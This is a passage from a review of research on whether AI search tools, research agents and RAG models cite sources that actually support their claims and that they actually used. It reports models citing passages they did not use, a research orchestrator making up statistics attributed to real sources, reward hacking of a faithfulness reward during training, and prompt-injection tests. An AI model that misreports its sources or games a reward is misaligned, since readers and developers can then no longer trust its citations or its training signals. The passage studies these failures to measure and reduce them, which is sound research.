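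The judges' errors also widen the gap. HallOumi was too strict, and correcting for that narrows the gap by about 10 of the 42 points. Grok 4.1 Fast was too lenient, both here and in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*.

Neither team scored its overviews by the other's rules, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the gap. Google may also have changed the product between April and September. The lower figure is the better guide for a reader who clicks on a citation, while the higher one is the better guide to whether Google's overviews contain facts that none of their sources mention.

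### Research agents

Deep research agents run many searches and then write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions drawn from a set of 130. They ran every model in their own agent, so the results may not match those of the vendors' research products. For each cited sentence, a program fetched the cited page, and a judge model checked whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

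For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims the models cited them for. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but only 48% of the citations supported the claim. A reader who opened a few links and checked only that they worked and were on topic would find almost nothing wrong with such a report.

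More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, which are the steps in which an agent searches or opens a page, and measured how often the cited page supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues explain the results by saying that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. The results fit this explanation, but the scoring method may also have contributed. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer research leads a model to write longer passages between citations, the program checks more sentences against a page that was never meant to support them. Onweller and colleagues calibrated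 the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they do not report its error rates, so readers can't correct the scores for its errors.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied where the errors arise in three open-source research systems, each of which divides the work among several agents. Searchers find and condense pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. As information passes from one agent to the next, either the facts or their citations can get lost.

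On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a leaderboard for research reports. Hirsch and colleagues used the page text saved in each system's log, so pages that had changed or gone offline could not affect the result.

They then compared each faulty sentence with the material that the agent had in front of it when it wrote the sentence. The three systems failed in different ways:

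- In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations, meaning that nothing in the agent's input supported the sentence. In the rest, the input did contain the information, but the citations were missing or incomplete, or the agent had relied on notes that had no citation themselves.
- In MS-Agent, only about 11% were hallucinations. Some of its reports cited the identification numbers of the system's internal notes, which a reader can't look up.
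- In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations. The orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that did not contain it.

A low support rate can therefore mean that a system invented facts or that it failed to cite its sources properly. An unsupported sentence from AI-Q may well be true and come from a page the system read, while one from TrajectoryKit is probably invented. Readers get little warning of this from the reports. TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality, even though fewer than one in ten of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them.

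Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the underlying model explains much of the difference, because TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, while the other two use stronger models for the final report. They did not test this by swapping the models. Their tracing method's verdicts also matched those of human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

Two simple changes to AI-Q each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70% on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each recall figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

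### News

Two tests of news citations in 2025 measured something slightly different from whether sources support answers. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

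The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3 94% of the time. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited broken or made-up links.

People rarely use AI search to trace a quotation, and some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, so these error rates don't carry over to ordinary questions. Still, a tool that could not find an article could have reported that, and most rarely did. Broken links may be less of a problem now. In the 2026 test by Onweller and colleagues, about 94% of the links from two newer Gemini models worked, although the task was different and the models ran in another agent.

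The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used more typical questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, journalists from public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20% (EBU, 2025). Sourcing problems, which included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for every other assistant.

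These percentages count whole answers, so they can't be compared directly with rates per claim. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 11% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Longer answers also have more chances to fail. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026, which suggests no newer round had appeared by then.

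### Better-supported overviews were not more accurate

To test whether overviews that follow their sources closely are more accurate, Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' checklists. On average, the overviews earned 39.3% of the available points for accuracy and completeness. Many lost points for omissions, but some included dangerous advice. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made at least one such claim.

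An overview's score was almost unrelated to the share of its statements that had support. The rank correlation between the two was 0.01, where 1 means both measures put the overviews in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

Several things limit what this result shows. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost on the checklists, but support concerns only what an overview states, so an overview can follow its sources perfectly and still leave out a warning that the physicians wanted. The measurements are also noisy. An overview had only about four statements that HallOumi could score, so one classifier mistake could change its support rate by 25 percentage points. This noise pushes the correlation towards zero and could hide a modest relationship, though probably not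 a strong one. Among the shorter questions, the correlation was 0.06, which is very weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

Uncited overviews were more common on high-risk questions, which had higher scores in general, largely because overviews were good at telling people to seek emergency care. The similar averages for cited and uncited overviews could therefore hide a real disadvantage of having no citations.

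The result also concerns whole overviews. Agnoli and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of individual statements, so the result doesn't show that an unsupported statement is as likely to be true as a supported one.

Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the missing relationship, and more than one may be right. The web pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, so that following them closely does not make an answer better. Gemini, the model that writes the overviews, may rely mainly on its memory, so that the retrieved pages have little effect on accuracy. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it (post-rationalization). Agnoli and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations using only the overviews. They would need to compare Gemini's answers to the same questions with and without retrieved pages.

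## Does the model cite sources it did not use?

To find out whether a model used the sources it cites, researchers have to change the passages it receives and see how its answers and citations respond. They have planted words in passages the model did not cite and altered facts in the passages. Models cited the passages with planted words in 2% to 57% of cases, but these figures don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

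### A causal definition

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper with the Berlin example, define use as causation. For a citation to be faithful, the system must have retrieved the document for the model, the document must support the claim, and it must have had a causal effect on the claim. The causal condition is the hard one to check. Wallat and colleagues don't think any single test can settle it, so they derive two consequences that should hold if a citation is faithful:

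1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same statement another way, for example from another document or from memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

A citation that passes both tests could still be unfaithful, but failing either one is evidence that it is. The first consequence is difficult to test from outside the model. If the answer stays the same after the document is changed, the model may never have used the document, or it may have used it originally and then switched to something else. Wallat and colleagues left that test to later work and designed an experiment to test the second consequence.

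### Planting words in the wrong passage

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions were 1,444 real user queries from a dataset called Natural Questions, which have answers in Wikipedia. For each question, a search system supplied five passages of about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The test then had four steps:

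1. The model answers the question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it names Carl Weathers and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase, here "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it. In this example, they use a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, which now breaks off with the actor's name.
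3. The model answers the question again, with the planted passage among its documents.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the planted passage for the same phrase. In this case it cites passages 1, 2 and 5, and passage 5 is the one about Nixon.

The cited phrases had a median length of four tokens, so a planted phrase rarely states a fact by itself. The results depended heavily on which passage received it:

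| Where the phrase went | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the planted passage for it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A passage the model judged relevant but did not cite | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The rates leave out the 30% to 37% of cases in which the phrase did not reappear, because there was no citation to compare. If all of those cases counted as passes, the rates would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

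The random passages were on unrelated topics, which probably explains their lower rate. A passage the model judged relevant may already mention *Rocky* or Apollo Creed, so an actor's name at the end looks more like evidence. Wallat and colleagues therefore checked whether the planted passages had accidentally become real sources. They took the 679 cases in which the model had cited a planted passage and gave the model only that passage. The model repeated its original statement in 17% of cases, compared with 38% when it received all the passages it had originally cited.

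They conclude that most planted passages did not contain the claim. That seems right, but the check is weak, because the statement usually did not reappear even with the original sources. They suggest that the model's output is unstable, or that some of the original citations were also unfaithful.

They suspect that the model looks for matching words when it chooses what to cite. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found some evidence for this inside a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its decision to add a citation relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document.

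### Adding a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence and planted four consecutive words from the sentence.

In one case, the model had to name the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the Wikipedia article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

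A change in the documents could affect citations even without the planted words, so the experiment needs a control. Khan and Bhuyan compare how often the model cites the passage with the words and without them:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

On Natural Questions, the model cited the planted passage for 52 of 371 claims. The control rate was 0 of 371, so the attributable rate is 14.0%.

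That control rate is zero by design. The researchers chose only passages that the original answer did not cite for the sentence being tested. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model ran in a mode that gives the same answer to the same input. A random passage, however, replaces one of the original five, so it might be cited even without planted words. Khan and Bhuyan ran that control across four models and found such citations in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

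These are the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counting only citations for the sentence that the words came from:

| Dataset | Uncited passage | Passage from another question | Passage cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% |

Khan and Bhuyan treat the uncited passages as their main result because a deployed system always has some. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers. They can't tell which of these differences lowers the rate, but a figure from one dataset clearly can't represent a model's general behavior. In the last column, only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate.

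### A misleading rate of 79% to 90%

Without a control, a planting test can produce a very high but meaningless rate. Suppose the first sentence of an answer cites passage 1 and the second cites passage 3. Researchers plant words from the first sentence in passage 3, then look for a citation to passage 3 anywhere in the new answer. They will usually find one, because the second sentence already cited that passage before the planting.

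When Khan and Bhuyan counted this way, the model cited the planted passage in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, it cited the passage in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected passages it already cited. The attributable rate was therefore negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points, which means that changing the passage made the model a little less likely to cite it.

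The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found also comes from passages that the model had cited for something else, but it does not have this flaw because they counted a case only if the model cited the planted passage for the same phrase. When Khan and Bhuyan counted by sentence in a similar way, the control rate fell to 1 in 876 claims, and an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points remained.

The 55% could also be somewhat too high because Wallat and colleagues did not rerun the model on unchanged passages, and they acknowledge that its output is unstable. Command R+ cited three of its five passages for a typical statement, so a second run might have added a new passage to the list by chance. The same applies to the 57%. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

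The two experiments also differ in how easily a model can fail. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the planted passage and keep the real sources, as it did with Carl Weathers. Qwen2.5 had one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the real source. This probably explains part of the gap between 57% and 14%. The models, the search systems and the treatment of changed answers also differed, so the gap is not evidence that Command R+ is less faithful.

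### What a moved citation shows

Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but in their conclusion they are more careful and apply the figure to the insertions. They planted words from Command R+'s own answer in a passage the model had marked as relevant but not cited. When those words appeared again in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan overgeneralize in a similar way when they write that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. They measured how often a citation moves after someone plants words to attract it.

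Ordinary passages don't have planted words. The passage that shares the most words with a sentence is often the one that contains the fact, so a model that chooses citations by matching words may still cite the right passage most of the time.

The planting rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations, as two imaginary models show. The first takes every fact from the passages but picks its citations by matching words. It would often fail the planting test, although most of its ordinary citations might be faithful. The second answers everything from memory and then finds a passage that supports each sentence. It would always pass the planting test, but none of its citations would be faithful.

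The Heath Ledger case has the same ambiguity. The cartoon summary does not support the claim, so the citation to it is bad. But the model may well have taken the actor's name from the article about him both times and chosen the citation separately. Khan and Bhuyan write that the model "knew the answer", but the experiment does not establish this.

Khan and Bhuyan also raise the more charitable possibility that a model citing the planted passage is following instructions too literally. The instruction in the prompt is to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the words are in the planted passage. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how many of their cases fit this description.

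Even so, a citation that switches to a cartoon because of four words is poor evidence of where the answer came from, whatever the model did internally.

### Changing the facts

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the consequence that Wallat and colleagues left for later. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false number and asked the question again. If the model still gives the original number, it must be using its memory, because that number is no longer in the passages.

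When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. The answer is wrong, but the model relied on the passages it cited. When the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model answered 1977, the correct year, and cited three passages that no longer gave that date.

Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has about 14 billion parameters. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation was almost no help in identifying which claims came from memory. Abbas and colleagues did not test today's leading models, which may behave differently.

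These rates come with conditions too. The further the false year was from the real one, the more often the models ignored it:

| Distance from the real year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving well. It may also have used the passage the first time and relied on memory only when the passage became implausible. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, and they think the smallest changes come closest to testing where a claim came from.

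Small details of the set-up also affect the measured rate. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title. Fixing this, and excluding cases where the question itself gave the number, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

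Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested numbers without any passages, and in 191 of those cases it still followed the altered passage. The model therefore usually follows the passage when it conflicts with the model's memory. The test can't show which of the two the model used when they agree, which is the most common situation.

### Training on right answers

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question, a program compares its final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. An agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

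Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same passages. The rates for planting in uncited passages barely differed from those of the original model:

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
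| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Only one of the twelve differences was statistically significant. R-Search did worse than the original model on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. If training had halved the rate on Natural Questions, the researchers would probably have noticed, but they could easily have missed an improvement of 2 or 3 points. The original rate on RAGTruth was only 2.9%, so it could not have fallen by 7 points. But the confidence intervals are narrower there, so even a 1-point improvement is unlikely.

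The agents might cite differently when they run their own searches, as their developers trained them to do. They also declined different numbers of questions, so the rates do not cover exactly the same questions. Search-R1 declined 42% of those from Natural Questions, and the original model declined 30%.

### Rewarding faithfulness directly

If rewarding correct answers doesn't improve citations, developers could reward something closer to faithfulness. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) proposes a reward for search agents that also covers factual grounding and the links between pieces of evidence. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces VERITAS, which rewards an agent when a judge model finds that its reasoning follows from the text it has just retrieved. In a check of 100 examples, the judge's verdicts matched a person's 91% of the time.

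The researchers applied VERITAS to the training of Search-R1 and compared several versions on seven sets of questions:

| What the training rewarded | Reasoning that follows the retrieved text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 60.8% | 43.1% |
| Correct answers and a set format | 36.3% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers, with the VERITAS reward phased in | 69.7% | 44.7% |
| Correct answers and the VERITAS reward from the start | 76.6% | 43.3% |

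Phasing in the reward improved the reasoning score by 9 points and accuracy by nearly 2. Agents that had the reward from the start got the highest reasoning score but lost most of the gain in accuracy. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent learned to score well on faithfulness in a way that hurt its performance on the task. With the format reward, the reasoning score fell by 24 points while accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the drop.

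VERITAS is only indirect evidence about citations because the experiment did not measure them. The judge compares the written reasoning with the retrieved text, which is closer to testing whether the text supports the reasoning than whether the model used the text. The researchers also used the same judge model to reward the agent and to score the result, so part of the gain may come from the agent learning what that judge accepts.

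Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. They have not tried it. Since they always planted the words at the end of a passage, a model might learn only to ignore stray words there.

There is better evidence that models can learn to report what influenced them. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with a piece of information, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion, that pointed to a particular answer. They asked the question four more times without the information. If the model gave that answer with the information but at most once without it, they counted the information as influential. They trained four open models to end each answer with a line that names the information only if it was influential.

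Each model's score was the average of how often it credited information that influenced its answer and how often it left out information that did not. Guessing would score 50%. Training raised the scores from 49–80% to 85–90%. Eleven leading models without this training scored 50–66% in a test with user suggestions.

The effect of training depended largely on what it targeted. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to mention the influence in its reasoning, and it learned to do so, but what it told the user was still no more accurate than guessing. Training only on user suggestions made reports about other kinds of information worse. Most of these tests involved a single piece of information and a short answer, which is a much easier task than reporting which of five passages influenced each sentence of a long answer.

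## Can the source behind a sentence be traced inside the system?

A model generates its citations as text, just as it generates any report of what influenced it. Instead of relying on these, researchers can compute how strongly a sentence depends on each passage, by removing passages or by examining the numbers inside the model. This works fairly well when only one passage contains the fact and the model hadn't learned it in training, but much less well when several passages contain it or the model could have answered without them.

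### Removing one passage

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone who can read those probabilities can take a sentence the model has already written and compute how likely the model was to write it. To test a passage, researchers delete it from the input and compute the probability of the same sentence again:

effect of a passage = log p(sentence | all passages) − log p(sentence | all passages except this one)

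If deleting a passage cuts the probability of the model generating the sentence from 0.60 to 0.15, the passage's effect is log 4, or about 1.39. A passage whose deletion doesn't change the probability scores 0. Measuring this effect for each passage in turn is called leave-one-out attribution.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls methods of this kind "contributive" because they look for the text that caused a statement, while "corroborative" methods look for text that supports it. The two can give different results. If a model misreads a page and writes something false, there may be no supporting text, but a contributive method should still identify the misread page.

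When researchers test one sentence of a longer answer, they keep the earlier sentences in place. This can hide a passage's influence. If the first sentence contains a date, the model can repeat it in the third sentence without the passage the date came from.

### ContextCite: many random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random combinations of text instead of one piece at a time. Their method, ContextCite, has four steps:

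1. Divide the input into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of sources and compute the probability of the original statement. Repeat this 32 to 256 times with different selections.
3. Convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better than probabilities do.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present: b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i.

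The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero, which is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. It also means the method needs only a few runs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

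Cohen-Wang and colleagues test ContextCite in two ways. They remove the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measure how far the log-probability of the statement falls. They also delete new random sets of sources, add up the weights of the sources that remain each time, and check whether these sums rank the deletions in the same order as the statement's actual probabilities. On two small models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and text similarity.

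Both scores measure how well the method predicts the effects of deleting text, so a good score doesn't show that the top source is where the model got the fact. Tests with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response, give better evidence because the researchers know what caused the response. In these tests, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But an injected instruction is easy to identify, because nothing else in the input is likely to have the same effect.

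### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose passages A and B both contain the fact stated in a sentence. The sentence has a probability of 0.95 with both passages, 0.94 with either one alone, and 0.20 with neither. Deleting either passage lowers the probability by only 0.01 because the other still supplies the fact. Leave-one-out therefore suggests that neither passage matters, although the sentence depends on having at least one of them.

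The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this mistake. Imagine adding the passages to the input one at a time in a random order. A passage's Shapley value is the average rise in probability at the moment it is added. Half the time A comes first and raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.94. Half the time it comes second and raises it from 0.94 to 0.95:

Shapley value of A = ½ × (0.94 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.94) = 0.375

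B has the same value, and together they account for the full difference of 0.75 between having both passages and having neither.

Now suppose the model already knows the fact, so that the sentence has a probability of 0.93 without any passage:

| | The model needs a passage | Model memory is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability with only one of them | 0.94 | 0.94 |
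| Probability with neither | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Leave-one-out effect of A | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.375 | 0.01 |

Leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, can give the same result when several passages support a sentence as when the model can write it from memory. A single run with no passages is enough to tell these cases apart, because the sentence should stay probable only in the second. But even if its probability in that run is 0.93, this shows only that the model could have written the sentence from memory, not that it did so when it had the passages.

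Shapley values divide credit among copies, so if ten passages contained the fact, each would get about 0.075, and a system that cited only passages scoring above 0.1 would cite none of them. Exact values also require a run for every combination of passages, which is 1,024 runs for ten passages and more than a million for twenty, so researchers estimate them from a sample of combinations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that its estimate assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap.

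ContextCite does better than leave-one-out here because its random deletions sometimes remove both copies. If all four combinations occur equally often and the LASSO penalty is left out, A and B get equal weights of about 2.2. But the fitted model predicts probabilities of 0.98 with both passages, 0.85 with one and 0.40 with neither, while the real ones are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.20. A model that adds up separate effects can't represent a case where either passage is enough on its own. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about pieces of text that interact in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*.

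Another option is to test whether a source is sufficient as well as necessary. *SelfCite* (2025) rewards a model during training according to how well its citations pass both tests:

reward = log p(sentence | only the cited text) − log p(sentence | everything except the cited text)

In the example where the model needs a passage, citing A alone gives a reward of log 0.94 − log 0.94 = 0. Citing both copies gives log 0.95 − log 0.20, or about 1.56. The reward therefore favours citing every copy, even though a reader needs only one to check the sentence.

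Real documents commonly repeat the same fact in several places. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined benchmark questions about long PDFs, where labels mark the location of the evidence. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The label points to a chart on page 7, but the 92% figure also appears in that page's text and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. In a sample of 154 questions, 19.5% had a copy of a needed fact outside the labelled evidence. An AI model identified the copies, and two people who checked a sample of its work thought it had missed some.

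Yuan and colleagues then hid the evidence from four models. GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 questions whose evidence had copies. It still answered 30 correctly when they hid only the labelled evidence, but only 17 when they hid every known copy. Across the four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct in the first test but not the second. Someone who ran only the first test could easily have concluded that those answers didn't depend on the document. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17 remaining correct answers might have come from memory, guesses, or copies that nobody found.

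Hiding every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact being in the document, but as Yuan and colleagues point out, it can't show which copy the model read. The Shapley values have the same limit. A and B would each score 0.375 even if the model had taken the fact only from A, as long as it would have used B if A were missing. If the model cites A, no removal test can settle whether A was its actual source.

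### MIRAGE: from words to passages

MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, traces individual words in two steps.

The method first finds the words in the answer that depend on the retrieved passages. At each point in the answer, it computes the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passages, keeping the answer so far the same. It measures the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p_with × log(p_with / p_without) over all possible tokens. In the basic version, a token counts as context-sensitive if its divergence is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average.

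MIRAGE then links each of these tokens to the passages. It finds the token the model would have generated without them, then computes a gradient for each passage word, which measures how much a tiny change to that word would affect the gap between the two tokens' probabilities. MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the words with the largest gradients, for example the top 5%. In one illustration, the word "few" in a document led the model to write "smaller" instead of "PC".

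One copy doesn't hide another's effect in the first step, because MIRAGE removes all the passages together. In the example above, it would compare 0.95 with 0.20 when the model needs a passage, and 0.95 with 0.93 when memory is enough. The gradient step is less reliable. A tiny change to A may have little effect while B is still there, so both gradients could be small. MIRAGE would still select some words, because it picks the largest gradients even if they are all small. Its threshold for context-sensitive words is also relative, so it can flag words in an answer that hardly depends on the passages.

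Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human labels on short answers in five languages. The two agreed 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after the researchers tuned the threshold on labelled examples. An entailment classifier with machine translation matched the labels 84.2% of the time. But the annotators had judged whether each document supported the answer, so agreement with them is evidence only that the citations are plausible, as Qi and colleagues also say.

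### How one small model decides to cite

Removal and gradients trace where the words of a sentence came from, but the citation marker may have a different cause. Van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether the model adds a marker.

Researchers gave a model each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence with a full stop.

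The decision was spread over many components:

- In the model's first layer, a feed-forward block (a part of the network that processes each token separately) enriches the representation of "Uganda" in the document. Later layers carry this to "Uganda" in the question, where it seems to act as a flag that the name has already appeared. The question is the same in both runs, but patching the values at this one word was enough to restore or break the citation behaviour.
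- In the middle layers, many attention heads, which move information between words, each contribute a little. One of them, head 8 in layer 15, was especially important. Replacing its output with the output from the irrelevant run removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour.
- In the later layers, components including head 13 in layer 24 raise the score of the citation bracket relative to the full stop.

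The behaviour was easy to disrupt but hard to create. Copying a single component from the relevant run typically restored only 10% to 30% of it, which suggests that several conditions must hold before the model cites a source.

The researchers also strengthened and weakened the outputs of these components. Multiplying one group's outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. Multiplying another group's outputs by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. Across the full set of questions, strengthening the outputs also produced slightly more citations to irrelevant documents.

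They then tried the same components on 6,808 harder questions with several documents. The share of answers that cited all the required documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative gain, but the model still failed on almost every question.

These interventions show that the components control the marker, but not that the restored citations are faithful. Making a model cite more often doesn't change where it got its answer. Van Dort and Heuss suspect that the model chooses its citations in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer, because the model's internal representation of the answer word was not among the strongest influences on the decision to cite. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't check how far the two processes overlap.

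The set-up also limits the conclusion about matching names, because the irrelevant documents were randomly chosen facts with a similar sentence structure and would rarely have mentioned Uganda. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. Because the model had only one document to cite, the experiment shows how it decides whether to cite but not how it chooses between sources.

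The mechanism may differ even between closely related models. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters as they wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. They measured the activity of the attention heads, which read from the documents, and the feed-forward blocks, which are thought to recall stored knowledge. When the smaller model cited correctly, the two tended to push its internal state in the same direction. In the larger model, correct citations were associated with the two contributing separate information.

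In both models, recall activity was stronger when the citation was correct. Dassen and colleagues suggest the model is checking the documents against its memory. The finding also fits post-rationalization, since strong recall could mean the model already knew the fact. Their data can't separate these explanations, because they count a citation as correct when a judge model finds support for the claim in the cited document.

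### Cost, access and accuracy

The methods differ greatly in the resources they use and in what they need from the model. Abbas and colleagues also tested several of them on the same task, identifying which claims came from memory and which came from the passages. They took the correct labels from their experiment with altered facts. The last column of the table gives the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

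| Method | Model runs for one sentence | What it needs | Telling memory from passages |
|---|---|---|---|
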